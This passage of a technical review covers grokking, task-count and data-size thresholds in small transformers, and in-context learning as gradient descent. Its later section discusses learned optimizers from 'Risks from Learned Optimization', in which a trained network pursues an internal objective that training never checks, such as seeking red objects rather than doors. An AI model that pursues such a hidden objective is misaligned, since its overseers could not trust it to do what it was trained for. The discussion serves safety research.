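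However, a threshold exists even without weight decay. If an implicit preference for the general solution produces it, $\lambda$ would matter only once it was strong enough to add noticeably to that preference. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, and they suggest a similar explanation, in which the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. If the built-in preference ranked circuits by something other than weight norm, however, $n_{crit}$ should shift when weight decay becomes weak. Their overlapping curves suggest either that weight decay was strong enough to dominate or that both preferences rank the circuits alike.

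Another possibility is that strong weight decay makes a network behave like a smaller one. Raventós and colleagues' 4-layer network, which is half as wide as their standard one, has a threshold of about $2^{11.5}$ tasks, compared with $2^{14.5}$ for the standard network, and it matches ridge regression less closely. Stronger weight decay has the same two effects. It could therefore lower $M^*$ by limiting how precisely the network can store its tasks, in which case a trade-off between loss and penalty isn't needed to explain the drop.

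### Other differences between the two experiments

| | Varma and colleagues | Raventós and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same examples at every step | New sequences at every step, from $M$ fixed tasks |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on exact answers | Squared error on noisy targets |
| Starting point | A network that has already grokked | Random weights |
| End of training | When test accuracy settles, or after 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls to zero |
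| Threshold | Subset size at which final test accuracy collapses | Number of tasks at which more sequences begin to help on new tasks |
| Effect of stronger weight decay | None | Lower threshold |

Differences in initial weights could explain part of the disagreement. Networks that start from random weights have to find the general solution, and weight decay may affect how soon they do. In modular addition, networks needed more examples to find the general solution than to keep it, so a threshold measured from random weights might depend on $\lambda$ there too.

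Training for a fixed number of steps can make a threshold appear to depend on weight decay when it doesn't, as the failed grokking runs at low $\lambda$ suggest. Raventós and colleagues' measure is less prone to this problem than a single test at the end of training, because it compares two amounts of training to determine which way the network is moving. They also found the same threshold with twice as many steps, but only at their standard settings. Nobody knows whether the lower thresholds under strong weight decay would persist in much longer runs.

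Whether the data is fresh or fixed is harder to separate from the loss gap, because it partly determines the gap. A network trained on new noisy sequences can't memorize the noise, so it can beat ridge regression on the training data only by using what it has learned about the $M$ tasks.

Two experiments would test the loss gap more directly. The first would repeat the ungrokking runs with some wrong labels in the training set, so that memorizing gives a lower loss than generalizing. The collapse should then occur at a subset size that depends on $\lambda$. The second would vary weight decay in a task-count experiment where copying and memorizing both answer every training sequence, as in Nguyen and Reddy's classification problem. Weight decay should have little effect there on which solution a network keeps, although it could still change which one it learns first.

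### Larger networks and the number of tasks

Model size affects $M^*$ only up to a point. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or widening the embeddings (the internal vectors that represent each input) raised the threshold of their small network, but widening the embeddings of the standard network had no visible effect. They suggest that storage still matters at the small network's size but not at the standard network's.

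A transformer of this type has about 12 times the square of the embedding width in weights per layer, which comes to about 1.6 million weights for the standard network and 200,000 for the small one. At their thresholds, where the networks stop moving toward memorizing, the lists of training tasks contain about 185,000 and 23,000 numbers. Both networks would therefore have between eight and nine weights available to store each number.

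This fits the plain capacity view, which predicts that a network generalizes when it no longer has room for all its tasks. But if the threshold were proportional to the number of weights, widening the standard network should have raised it further. The earlier test against a blurred memory also counts against the simplest version of this view, since networks near the threshold did better on new tasks than a predictor that stored the same tasks imprecisely.

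The storage limit proposed in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* may explain why width stops mattering. In that study's reduced model, the number of tasks the memorizing circuit could hold stopped growing once the vector that identifies a task had about 100 entries. The small regression network's embeddings have 64 entries and the standard network's have 128, on either side of that length. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different tasks and architectures. Adding layers to the standard network may still be worth trying, because the reduced model's limit came mainly from the layers that recall each task's details.

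Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers. They found that wider layers made memorizing more likely and moved the boundary between memorizing and generalizing to higher task counts. Their formula reproduces the effect through the exponent $\beta$, which controls how heavily a solution is penalized for its complexity. The fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially as width increased.

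Small changes in $\beta$ matter because the memorizing program is long. For a list of tasks that needs a million bits, the penalty is proportional to $1{,}000{,}000^{\beta}$ if we ignore the length of the short general program. This power is 1,000 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 250 at $\beta = 0.4$. With a quarter of the penalty, the network needs a quarter of the evidence to switch to memorizing. If evidence grows as the square root of training time, the switch comes after one sixteenth as many steps.

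These results support the cost account less than they seem to. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\beta$ separately for each network, so their formula fits the effect of width but doesn't predict it. They take the fall in $\beta$ to mean that larger networks may penalize complexity less. But behavior would change in the same way if wide layers memorized faster, as the race view requires, or if they had more capacity.

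Nguyen and Reddy's copying networks showed that a threshold can appear even when a network has not run out of capacity. In regression, the evidence from model size is consistent with a capacity limit in small networks and some other cause in larger ones. Changing a network's size changes its capacity, its learning speeds and the penalty on each solution together. The interventions on Markov-chain networks are better evidence about the cause, because each changed the learning speed of one solution with little effect on the other.

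### Larger networks and the number of examples

When trained on a single task, larger networks have needed more examples in one setting and fewer in another. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained small transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied the starting weights by 10 and used weak weight decay to produce grokking. A one-layer network fitted the training reviews early, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, then rose to about 87%.

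They define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training set almost perfectly and also reaches a chosen test accuracy. They then trained networks with internal vectors of 16 to 256 entries on 10% to 100% of about 21,000 reviews. Networks with longer vectors needed a larger share of the reviews to exceed 80% test accuracy, and had lower accuracy averaged over all the shares. Networks with more layers, from two up to six, also needed more reviews.

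This result fits the idea that larger networks memorize more efficiently, so the general solution needs more examples to become the better option, but it is weak evidence that $n_{crit}$ shifts. Zhu and colleagues point out that their quantity differs from that of Varma and colleagues, which is the point where two circuits are equally strong. Test accuracy on reviews improves gradually with more data, and a larger network could need more reviews just because it overfits more. The set-up also deliberately slows learning. In the researchers' approximation, the time to generalize increases with the starting weight norm, which is usually greater in a larger network, so some of the wide networks may have needed more time rather than more data.

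Their result also conflicts with the usual experience that larger language models do better with the same data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this result is peculiar to learning one difficult task with weak regularization.

Modular addition shows the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks needed fewer sums to generalize, possibly because the trigonometric procedure needs room for several frequencies and a wider network can carry it out more efficiently. By contrast, a network can classify many reviews from a few telling words, so extra width may mostly help it memorize.

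The efficiency account allows $n_{crit}$ to rise or fall with model size, because $n_{crit}$ depends on how much weight norm the memorizing and generalizing solutions need to reach equal scores, and size can lower either norm. This makes the account hard to refute with experiments that vary only size. Researchers could test it better by using Varma and colleagues' method to compare these norms at several widths, then predicting which way $n_{crit}$ would move.

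*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) is the only direct test of the race view on model size. It compared the width at which grokking begins with the width at which the measured times for memorizing and generalizing cross. It covered six moduli and seven strengths of weight decay, but only 19 of the 42 combinations gave both measurements. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the only strength with results for all six moduli, the crossing width ranked the moduli in the same order as the grokking width. Across the whole sample, however, the crossing width did not improve predictions of the grokking width based on the modulus and weight decay alone. The sample is small, but it gives little support to the claim that the balance of learning times sets the minimum model size.

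### Grokking below the critical size

A trained network can help another generalize from fewer examples than that network would need on its own. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on 35% of the sums modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second network, the student, on sums modulo 107. The student learned from both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. The researchers took these probabilities at the position of the plus or minus sign, hoping to pass on what the two problems have in common.

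Without a teacher, students did not generalize from 25% of the table or less. With 20%, they failed even after 30,000 steps, but with a teacher they generalized quickly. Both results at 20% held with or without weight decay.

The researchers' claim that 25% is the critical threshold "below which generalization becomes impossible" is too strong. One of Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking networks eventually generalized fully from 1,532 sums, 12% of a similar table, although it took about 18 million passes through the data. Students without a teacher failed to generalize from two training sets, and even the smaller, 20% of the table, has more sums than that, about 2,290. The 25% threshold therefore marks the size below which networks fail to generalize within tens of thousands of steps, and it lies well above $n_{crit}$.

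Distillation thus changes how a network reaches the general solution, but there is no evidence that it moves $n_{crit}$, the dataset size at which that solution becomes more efficient than memorization. The teacher supplies information that the labels lack, so the number of examples no longer measures how much information the student receives. To test whether $n_{crit}$ had moved, researchers could remove the teacher once the student generalized, continue training with weight decay on ever smaller subsets, and see whether accuracy collapsed at the same size as in ordinary ungrokking.

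Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi also claim to refute theories that attribute grokking to weight decay, because the weight norms of their student networks rose as the networks generalized. This conclusion holds for distillation, where the teacher pushes the student directly toward a general solution, but it does not carry over to training on labels alone. When they trained networks without a teacher on 30% of the table, those with weight decay grokked, while those without it did not grok within 15,000 steps.

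They also continued training the teacher on the new modulus, with as little as 10% of the table, or about 1,150 sums. It generalized quickly to the new sums, although with few examples its accuracy stayed at about 92% until around step 28,000, when it jumped to 100%. Varma and colleagues used more than 1,150 examples for every network they started from random weights, but their grokked networks kept 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

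## Experiments that vary tasks and examples together

Varying the number of tasks $M$ and the number of examples $n$ in one network avoids the differences in loss, optimizer and noise that complicate comparisons between separate experiments. It also tests a simple version of the common explanation, that a network stops memorizing because it has too many answers to store. If that is right, only the total $M \times n$ should matter, and extra examples could make up for missing tasks.

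### Two counts in one network

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, ran this experiment with modular arithmetic. Each task is a function

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}$$

with its own coefficients $a$ and $b$. Each coefficient can take 29 values, so there are 841 possible tasks, and each task has 841 possible inputs $(x, y)$. The researchers trained on $M$ of the tasks and on a fixed share of the inputs, the same for every task, and held back the rest of both.

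Each training sequence contains 32 examples (the context length $C$) of one task, and each example consists of $x$, $y$ and $z$. A transformer predicts every $z$ from what comes before it. The coefficients never appear in the sequence, so the transformer has to infer the task from the earlier examples. The transformers had two, four or six layers and trained for 200,000 steps.

Because the researchers held back both tasks and inputs, they could test three kinds of generalization. With 75% accuracy as the pass mark, the six-layer networks fell into four phases:

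| Phase | Training tasks, new inputs | New tasks, training inputs | New tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the training examples | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Generalizes on training tasks only | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Solves new tasks on familiar inputs | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Generalizes fully | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A network can therefore memorize at two levels. It can store the answer to every training input of every task, or it can learn how modular functions work and store only the coefficients of the $M$ training tasks. With 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs used for training, there are about 129,000 answers to store but only 512 coefficients.

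### Which count moves the network

With more examples, the six-layer network went from memorizing to solving new inputs on its training tasks. Single-task grokking depends on the number of examples in the same way. For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues found no generalization within 40,000 passes through the data when they trained on 10% or 20% of the addition table, grokking at 30% to 50%, and immediate generalization at 60% or more.

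Whether a network could solve new tasks depended mainly on how many tasks it was trained on. The six-layer network solved them when trained on 256 (about 30% of all possible tasks) or more. It needed more training tasks with the larger moduli 37 and 47.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* repeated the experiment on a grid of 32 to 512 tasks and 30% to 80% of the inputs, with four runs per combination. Accuracy on new tasks with familiar inputs was high from 256 tasks upward, whatever the share of inputs. The total number of stored answers therefore can't be the only thing that matters. A network trained on 256 tasks with 30% of the inputs gets about 65,000 different answers, and one trained on 128 tasks with 80% gets about 86,000, but only the first solves new tasks.

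The number of tasks and the number of examples interact on the hardest test, which combines new tasks with new inputs. Networks passed it only at the highest task counts, and the share of inputs mattered there too, since one of the study's two training methods did well only with the largest shares. The test requires a network to handle unfamiliar numbers as well as unfamiliar coefficients, so having many tasks doesn't make up for too few examples.

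### Why training accuracy falls

As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell. He and colleagues conclude that the network had switched from picking a task out of a memorized list to working out the coefficients from the examples. They suggest that the switch happens when the network can no longer store all the tasks.

The memorized list helps much less here than in noisy regression because the modular examples contain no noise. One example leaves 29 of the 841 coefficient pairs possible, and a list of 256 randomly chosen tasks would narrow these to nine or ten. A second example almost always identifies the task, with or without the list. The list therefore helps with only the first two of the 32 predictions and lowers the average cross-entropy loss by about 0.04. With 512 tasks, the advantage is less than half as large.

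A perfect general solution would answer about 30 of the 32 examples correctly, so a large fall in training accuracy means that the network carries out the general solution badly. The fall was steepest in the two-layer network. The loss gap between the memorizing and general solutions exists here too, but it is too small to explain the fall.

The storage explanation also needs refining, because the coefficients of 256 tasks are only 512 numbers below 29, and the six-layer network has roughly 19 million weights. If there is a limit, it must be on using the stored tasks, since the network has to compute a different function for each one. This would match the recall bottleneck in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

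### Depth, fading and a missing phase

The six-layer network trained on 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs first learned to solve new tasks, then lost much of this ability (transience). When trained on 512 tasks, the network kept the ability. He and colleagues attribute the decline to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits. The pattern also fits the two thresholds in the Markov-chain experiments, with 256 tasks falling between them.

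Some four-layer networks showed the same fading, which disappeared when the researchers added either tasks or examples. The effect of examples is surprising if the network returns to a list of tasks, because the length of that list doesn't depend on the number of examples. The network may partly return to storing individual answers, which takes more room as $n$ grows. But the test also used new inputs, so extra examples may have helped the network with unfamiliar numbers. Testing the fading networks on new tasks with familiar inputs would distinguish these two explanations.

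As the number of tasks grew, the two-layer network went straight from memorizing examples to solving new tasks, without a phase in which it generalized only on its training tasks. He and colleagues attribute this to the network's low capacity, which would leave it unable to use a long list of tasks.

With 256 tasks, the four-layer network could solve new tasks at the end of training, but the two-layer network could not. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, however, the smaller network had the lower threshold. Memorizing is harder for a smaller network, but learning the general solution may be harder too, and the net effect on the threshold depends on the problem.

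### What the general solution looks like

To find out how the networks solved new tasks, He and colleagues gave them a few examples and then tested every possible input. The results suggest that the networks used two methods. When $a = b = 6$, for example, the input $(1, 2)$ gives 18 and $(3, 1)$ gives 24.

- **Ratio matching.** The network looks for an earlier example that is a multiple of the new input. The input $(2, 4)$ is twice $(1, 2)$, so its answer is twice 18, which is 36, or 7 modulo 29.
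- **Modular regression.** The network combines several examples. The input $(4, 3)$ is the sum of $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, so its answer is 18 + 24 = 42, or 13 modulo 29.

With one example, both the two-layer and four-layer networks gave correct answers for multiples of it, as expected from ratio matching. With about ten examples, the four-layer network switched to modular regression and was nearly perfect, while the two-layer network mostly continued to match ratios. If the inputs are random, 31 earlier examples include a multiple of the new input only about 65% of the time. Ratio matching therefore works for any task but not for every input, which helps explain the two-layer network's low accuracy on training tasks.

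Both methods require multiplication modulo 29, for which the networks' internal structure extends the one Nanda and colleagues found for addition, which works by adding angles on a circle. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 29, every number except 0 is a power of 27. For example, 2 is $27^{15}$ and 3 is $27^{19}$. The powers repeat every 28 steps, so their product is $27^{34} = 27^{6}$, which is 6. A network can therefore multiply by placing each number at the angle given by its exponent and adding the angles.

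In the two-layer network, one attention head (a unit that collects information from other positions in the sequence) arranges the input pairs in a circle of circles. The value of $x$ determines the position on a large ring, and each position holds a smaller ring of 28 points for the values of $y$. Zero, which is not a power of 27, sits at the center. A head in the next layer forms similar rings, but their arrangement changes with the task and the position in the sequence, which suggests this head carries information about the current task.

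These patterns were less regular in networks trained on fewer tasks, which could not solve new ones. This links the rings to the general solution but does not establish that they are necessary for it, because the evidence is mainly patterns in the networks' activity. He and colleagues also found nothing in the later processing layers that clearly matched the addition mechanism Nanda and colleagues identified.

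### How much the training recipe matters

The experiment worked only with a carefully arranged training set. The researchers chose tasks in groups of four by combining two values of $a$ with two values of $b$, so that each task shared a coefficient with others in its group. Every batch contained the same number of sequences from each task, and all tasks used the same inputs in the same order.

When the researchers used neither arrangement, the loss usually stayed at about 3.0, not far below the 3.4 expected from guessing. Learning was still uneven when they used all the arrangements. One four-layer network trained on 256 tasks learned six of them almost at once and the others much later.

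The threshold of 256 tasks is therefore specific to one way of choosing and presenting tasks, and random tasks could need a different number. There is some reason to expect a threshold would remain. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the linear-attention theory of Lu and colleagues to training tasks with a structured distribution, and finds that the transition still occurs at $M = d$, one task per dimension, whichever tasks the test uses. That model learns by linear regression, though, so the result may not extend to modular arithmetic.

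The phase diagrams also show the best performance reached for each combination of $M$ and $n$, not where a typical network ends up after 200,000 steps. He and colleagues stopped training early and kept the best of three runs for each combination, so a network that solved new tasks only briefly still counts as solving them.

Three runs are few for locating a boundary. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, changing the number of processor threads seemed at first to cut the share of runs that grokked from 95% to 55%, and changing the hardware seemed to cut it to 45%, but neither effect held up in a larger comparison. The repeat of the modular experiment on the grid is more reliable because it reports medians over four runs. It found the same boundary at 256 tasks.

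### Grokking several operations at once

Other researchers have trained one network on several operations and checked when it generalizes on each. These experiments show whether training on additional tasks changes the point or the time at which a network generalizes to new examples, but they don't test it on new tasks.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97, and on these two together with the sum of squares, $x^2 + y^2$. The operations shared all of the network except the final layer, and each used half of its table as training data. Xu ran each combination of operations and weight decay strength $\lambda$ three times. The table gives the average step at which accuracy on new sums reached 90%, for addition:

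| Weight decay, $\lambda$ | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 21,100 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 26,300 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 54,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 82,200 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 179,900 |
| 0 | No grokking | No grokking |

Weight decay has the same effect as in single-task grokking. For weight decay $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, the time to generalize is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. Without weight decay, no network generalized within the 50,000 to 250,000 steps that Xu allowed.

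Adding a third operation made the network take 1.6 to 1.9 times longer to learn addition, although it still saw as many examples of addition. This is the opposite of what we would expect if every additional task made memorizing harder and so sped up the switch to general solutions. But the third operation also needs its own general solution, which the shared layers have to make room for.

Xu reports that multiplication consistently generalizes first, then the sum of squares, then addition, and suggests that the sum of squares comes second because it shares structure with multiplication. This order held in all three runs at $\lambda = 1$, but in only six of the 15 runs across all strengths of weight decay. Multiplication came first or tied for first in 14 of the 15. With two operations, the gap was usually a few hundred steps out of at least 13,000, and addition came first on average at $\lambda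 = 0.1$.

The order also depends on the learning method. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) used a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between inputs and has no layers of neurons. Trained on addition and the sum of squares modulo 61, with 80% of the table, the model generalized abruptly on addition first and on the squares later. One model can thus go through separate transitions for separate tasks, even without a neural network.

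Extra tasks helped in other experiments. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) trained on 30% of each operation's table and found that mixing similar operations, such as $a + b$ with $ab + b$, promoted grokking. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) kept the dataset size fixed and varied the size of the network. Training on a hard arithmetic task together with an easier one made the smallest network that could learn the hard task two to seven times smaller, but pairing two hard tasks failed. Networks trained on the successful pairs represented numbers in an orderly way, for example by size or by whether they are even or odd, unlike networks trained on one task.

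These gains fit Baxter's theory, in which more tasks can substitute for more examples in learning what the tasks have in common. They also show why counting tasks is not enough, because a second task helps when the model learns a representation from it that is useful for the first, but can interfere when the two mostly compete for the same weights.

### Number of tasks or data per task

Changing the number of tasks usually changes another quantity too. If total training stays the same, doubling the number of tasks halves the training on each one. A network might then stop memorizing because it has more tasks to store or because it trains on each one less.

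In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tried to separate these causes in networks trained on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. Three main tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. As the number of minor tasks grew, the networks moved from recognizing stored tasks to inferring new ones. However, going from 64 to 1,024 minor tasks also cuts each one's share of the training data from about 0.16% to 0.01%.

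When Yan and colleagues held the data per minor task fixed, the transition disappeared over the range of task counts they could test. Widening the network or training for longer only delayed it. They conclude that the amount of data per task, not the network's capacity, drives the transition. They measure data per task as the number of fresh sequences, which is closer to training time than to the number of distinct examples $n$ in modular arithmetic.

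The conclusion is probably too strong. In the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues, quadrupling the number of sequences per task moved networks above the threshold further from the stored list, whereas it should have moved them closer if data per task were the only cause. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could reconcile the results. If the time needed for memorizing to take over grows faster than the number of tasks, then training in proportion to the number of tasks is long enough for memorizing at first but becomes too short as tasks are added. The transition would then reappear at a larger $M$, possibly beyond the range that Yan and colleagues could reach.

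Both solutions can also operate in a single network. In their networks, the activity used to recognize the main tasks and the activity used to infer new tasks lay in almost perpendicular sets of directions. In the Markov-chain network, suppressing the directions for new tasks removed nearly all of the benefit of context on new tasks and about 2% of the benefit on the main tasks. Suppressing the directions for the main tasks badly hurt performance on the main tasks and removed about 13% of the benefit on new ones. Adding tasks thus seems to build a separate ability to infer new tasks alongside the stored ones, at least when three tasks are common enough for the network to store them.

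A direct comparison would separately vary the number of tasks, the number of distinct examples per task and the number of training steps per task. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) includes one such control in its design, a network trained on 16 tasks for twice the usual number of steps, so that it trains on each task as often as a network with eight tasks does. The same control in the modular experiment would show whether 256 tasks are enough because of their number or because 200,000 steps give the network too little training on each task to memorize it.

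## Larger models and the emergence of learned optimizers

Most experiments on grokking and task counts used small networks and artificial problems. Whether larger models go through the same transitions matters to AI safety because a network might learn to solve new tasks by running a search or learning procedure of its own, the kind of general solution that most worries researchers in that field. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

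"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the concern that training rewards what a network does, while a learned optimizer also has an internal objective that training never checks directly. The paper gives the example of an agent trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally well in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would still navigate skillfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

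### Why varied tasks could favor learned search

Hubinger and colleagues give two arguments for why training might produce learned optimizers, and both resemble explanations of the task-count threshold. The first compares two uses of training effort, which they measure in bits, with each bit halving the remaining options. Training can tune the network's response to each task, or it can build a network that works out a response when given the task.

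Suppose that training supplies $P$ bits in total, that there are $M$ tasks, each needing a different response, and that building a procedure able to supply $x$ bits by itself costs $f(x)$ bits. The effort that goes into each task is then

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{M} + x$$

Training divides its tuning among all the tasks, but the learned procedure can apply its full $x$ bits to any task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure supplying 20 bits takes 1,200 bits to build. With 30 tasks, using those 1,200 bits for tuning would give each task 40 bits, so tuning is better. With 120 tasks, each would get only 10, so the procedure is better. The two are equally good at 60 tasks.

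The break-even point in the example is a task-count threshold, but more training does not move it once training has supplied enough bits to build the procedure. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, longer training on the same tasks favors memorizing.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that training finds the best division of effort. They point out that gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useful only once most of its parts are in place. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, copying had a mild form of this problem, making almost no visible progress for a long time.

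The second argument, based on compression, is that training could produce a general maze solver even from data containing only one maze, if it favors short descriptions strongly enough. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze is short. Memorizing takes many bits here because a single answer is long, whereas in the regression experiments it does so because there are many tasks.

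The maze example weakens the case for training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on varied tasks, a remedy that Hubinger and colleagues also propose. Narrow training might make learned optimizers less likely, but it could not rule them out if a single task is complicated enough. A preference for fast computation would discourage learned optimizers, because searching each time the network runs takes longer than retrieving a stored answer.

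### Double descent as evidence of a simplicity bias

The compression argument depends on training being biased toward compact solutions. Later in 2019, Hubinger argued in a post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, that double descent is strong evidence of such a bias. Near the interpolation threshold, very few settings of the weights fit the training data. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and its test error is lower, so training must favor solutions that generalize well. Hubinger attributed this to a bias toward simple and fast solutions, and added that such biases create strong incentives for learned optimizers because they are compact. The argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, however, implies that a bias toward fast solutions should discourage them.

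In a follow-up post that month, he disputed the idea that simplicity will stop mattering as models grow. He argued that among models that fit their training data perfectly, the larger ones generalize better because they are simpler by some measure other than the number of weights. If that is right, the case for expecting learned optimizers becomes stronger with scale.

Readers raised several objections. One reader argued that double descent disappears when developers stop training as soon as performance on held-out data stops improving. Hubinger agreed but replied that the more interesting lesson is that bigger models have better biases. The reader accepted this and objected only to the idea of a sharp change between two regimes.

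Another reader pointed out that "simple" can mean smooth or short to describe. A function that jumps between two values at regular intervals has a short description but is not smooth. If training favors smooth functions, that gives little reason to expect search procedures, even if smooth functions and search procedures are both compressible. This objection is hard to answer because the second descent in linear regression comes from a preference for small weights, which need not be a preference for short programs. Wurgaft and colleagues also had to fit an exponent to relate program length to the behavior of their transformers.

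A further objection was that search is not compact in a simple feed-forward network. A search program is short because it repeats the same few instructions, but such a network uses each weight only once per input, so every repetition needs its own copy of the weights. Transformers reuse their weights across positions in the input, but in parallel, so one repetition cannot build on the last. The objection is weaker for a language model that writes out intermediate steps, because it uses all its weights again for each word and can read what it has already written. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favor learned optimizers.

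One reader doubted that any of this is relevant to powerful systems, because he expected them to have too few weights to fit all their training data. He thought the case for learned optimizers should not rely on double descent. That seems right, since the argument from varied tasks does not depend on an interpolation threshold.

### What a shared mechanism would predict

If learned optimizers arise through the same mechanism as the task-count threshold, the small experiments suggest that adding distinct tasks should matter more than adding examples of the same tasks, and that stronger weight decay should lower the number of tasks required. At intermediate task counts, the optimizer might appear and then disappear during training, so a test at the end could miss it.

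The explanations differ on whether narrow training could remove an existing learned optimizer. If removal works like ungrokking, training on few enough tasks should cause it. If removal works like transience, it should be slow, and weight decay could prevent it. If the outcome depends only on which solution the network learns first, the optimizer should remain.

Narrowness is also hard to define. Chess is one game with fixed rules, but it has so many positions that a network cannot store an answer for each. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best chess programs of the time relied on explicit search. Further training on chess alone would be unlikely to make a network lose a search procedure it had learned.

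A network that stops solving new tasks may still have the procedure for solving them. Yan and colleagues found that one network can hold separate mechanisms for recognizing stored tasks and for inferring new ones. Narrow training could leave the mechanism for inferring new tasks unused but intact, and a little varied training might then restore the ability. Testing this would require measuring how quickly the ability returns, which a single accuracy score does not show.

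Varma et al., Singh et al. and Gibson et al. all worked with small networks, so their results do not show whether narrow training would remove a learned optimizer from a large language model. It is not even clear how to count the tasks in such a model's training data, since ordinary text is not divided into separate rules.

Most of the general solutions in these experiments are also not optimizers. The trigonometric procedure for modular addition is a fixed calculation, and copying a label only requires finding a match. Regression comes closest, because its general solution finds the task vector that best fits the examples in the input.

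### Optimization inside in-context learners

A network can match the answers of ridge regression without using optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) argue in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that transformers trained on small regression problems do use optimization, and that one layer can carry out one optimization step.

The calculation is short. Suppose that the estimate of the task vector starts at zero and that the loss is half the average squared error over the $C$ examples in the input. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $r$ gives

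$$\hat{w} = \frac{r}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i\, x_i, \qquad \hat{w}\cdot x = \frac{r}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

A simplified attention layer also computes the expression on the right. It compares the new input $x$ with each earlier input $x_i$, then sums the earlier targets, weighting each by the result of its comparison. Lu and colleagues' linear attention model forms the same average of $y_i x_i$. Von Oswald and colleagues report finding this construction in trained networks and hypothesize that in-context learning in language models works through similar mechanisms.

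Other work on regression finds that transformers refine an estimate in steps, but two papers differ on the algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reports that transformers can learn a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps to the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that transformers converge at the rate of second-order methods, which are much faster than ordinary gradient descent.

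Whether the regression networks count as learned optimizers depends on the definition, and Hubinger and colleagues say no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. The networks reduce error on a few examples, which is optimization in a plain sense. But Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives extend to the real world, and fitting 16 data points is not such an objective.

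*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) questions whether the result extends to language models. The regression networks train only on sequences of examples from the same family of tasks used to test them, whereas language models train to predict the next word of ordinary text and acquire the ability to learn from examples as a by-product.

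They also examine the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed by hand. The step size depends on the number of examples, but it is built into the weights, which stay fixed when that number changes from prompt to prompt. More than 99.99% of the entries in some of the weight matrices would have to be zero, whereas the matrices of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, contain far fewer values near zero. The comparison of zeros is weaker than it looks, because a network could do the same calculation in rotated coordinates with hardly any zeros.

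Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, and the order affected in-context learning differently from gradient descent on the same examples. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but the model could still be using a rougher learning procedure that gives more weight to some positions. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

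Research on the internals of language models points to another mechanism. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a comparison in which Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, which are attention heads that pass on a compact representation of the task. This seems closer to recognizing a familiar task than to fitting a new one, though a network could also build such a representation by fitting.

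### The dispute over grokking in realistic training

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking rarely occurs in realistic training. If they are right, the small experiments may reveal little about how large models acquire abilities. Researchers have mostly seen grokking on small algorithmic datasets, it weakens as the dataset grows, and attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings had failed when Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the starting weights, as Zhu and colleagues did to study critical data size in a language task.

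They still think grokking is worth studying as a test case for broader theories, and mention that a network's resistance to deliberately misleading inputs can keep improving after its ordinary test performance has leveled off.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that, even within modular arithmetic, the range of model sizes that grok reliably narrows as the modulus increases. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, none of the sampled model sizes showed delayed generalization in all ten runs.

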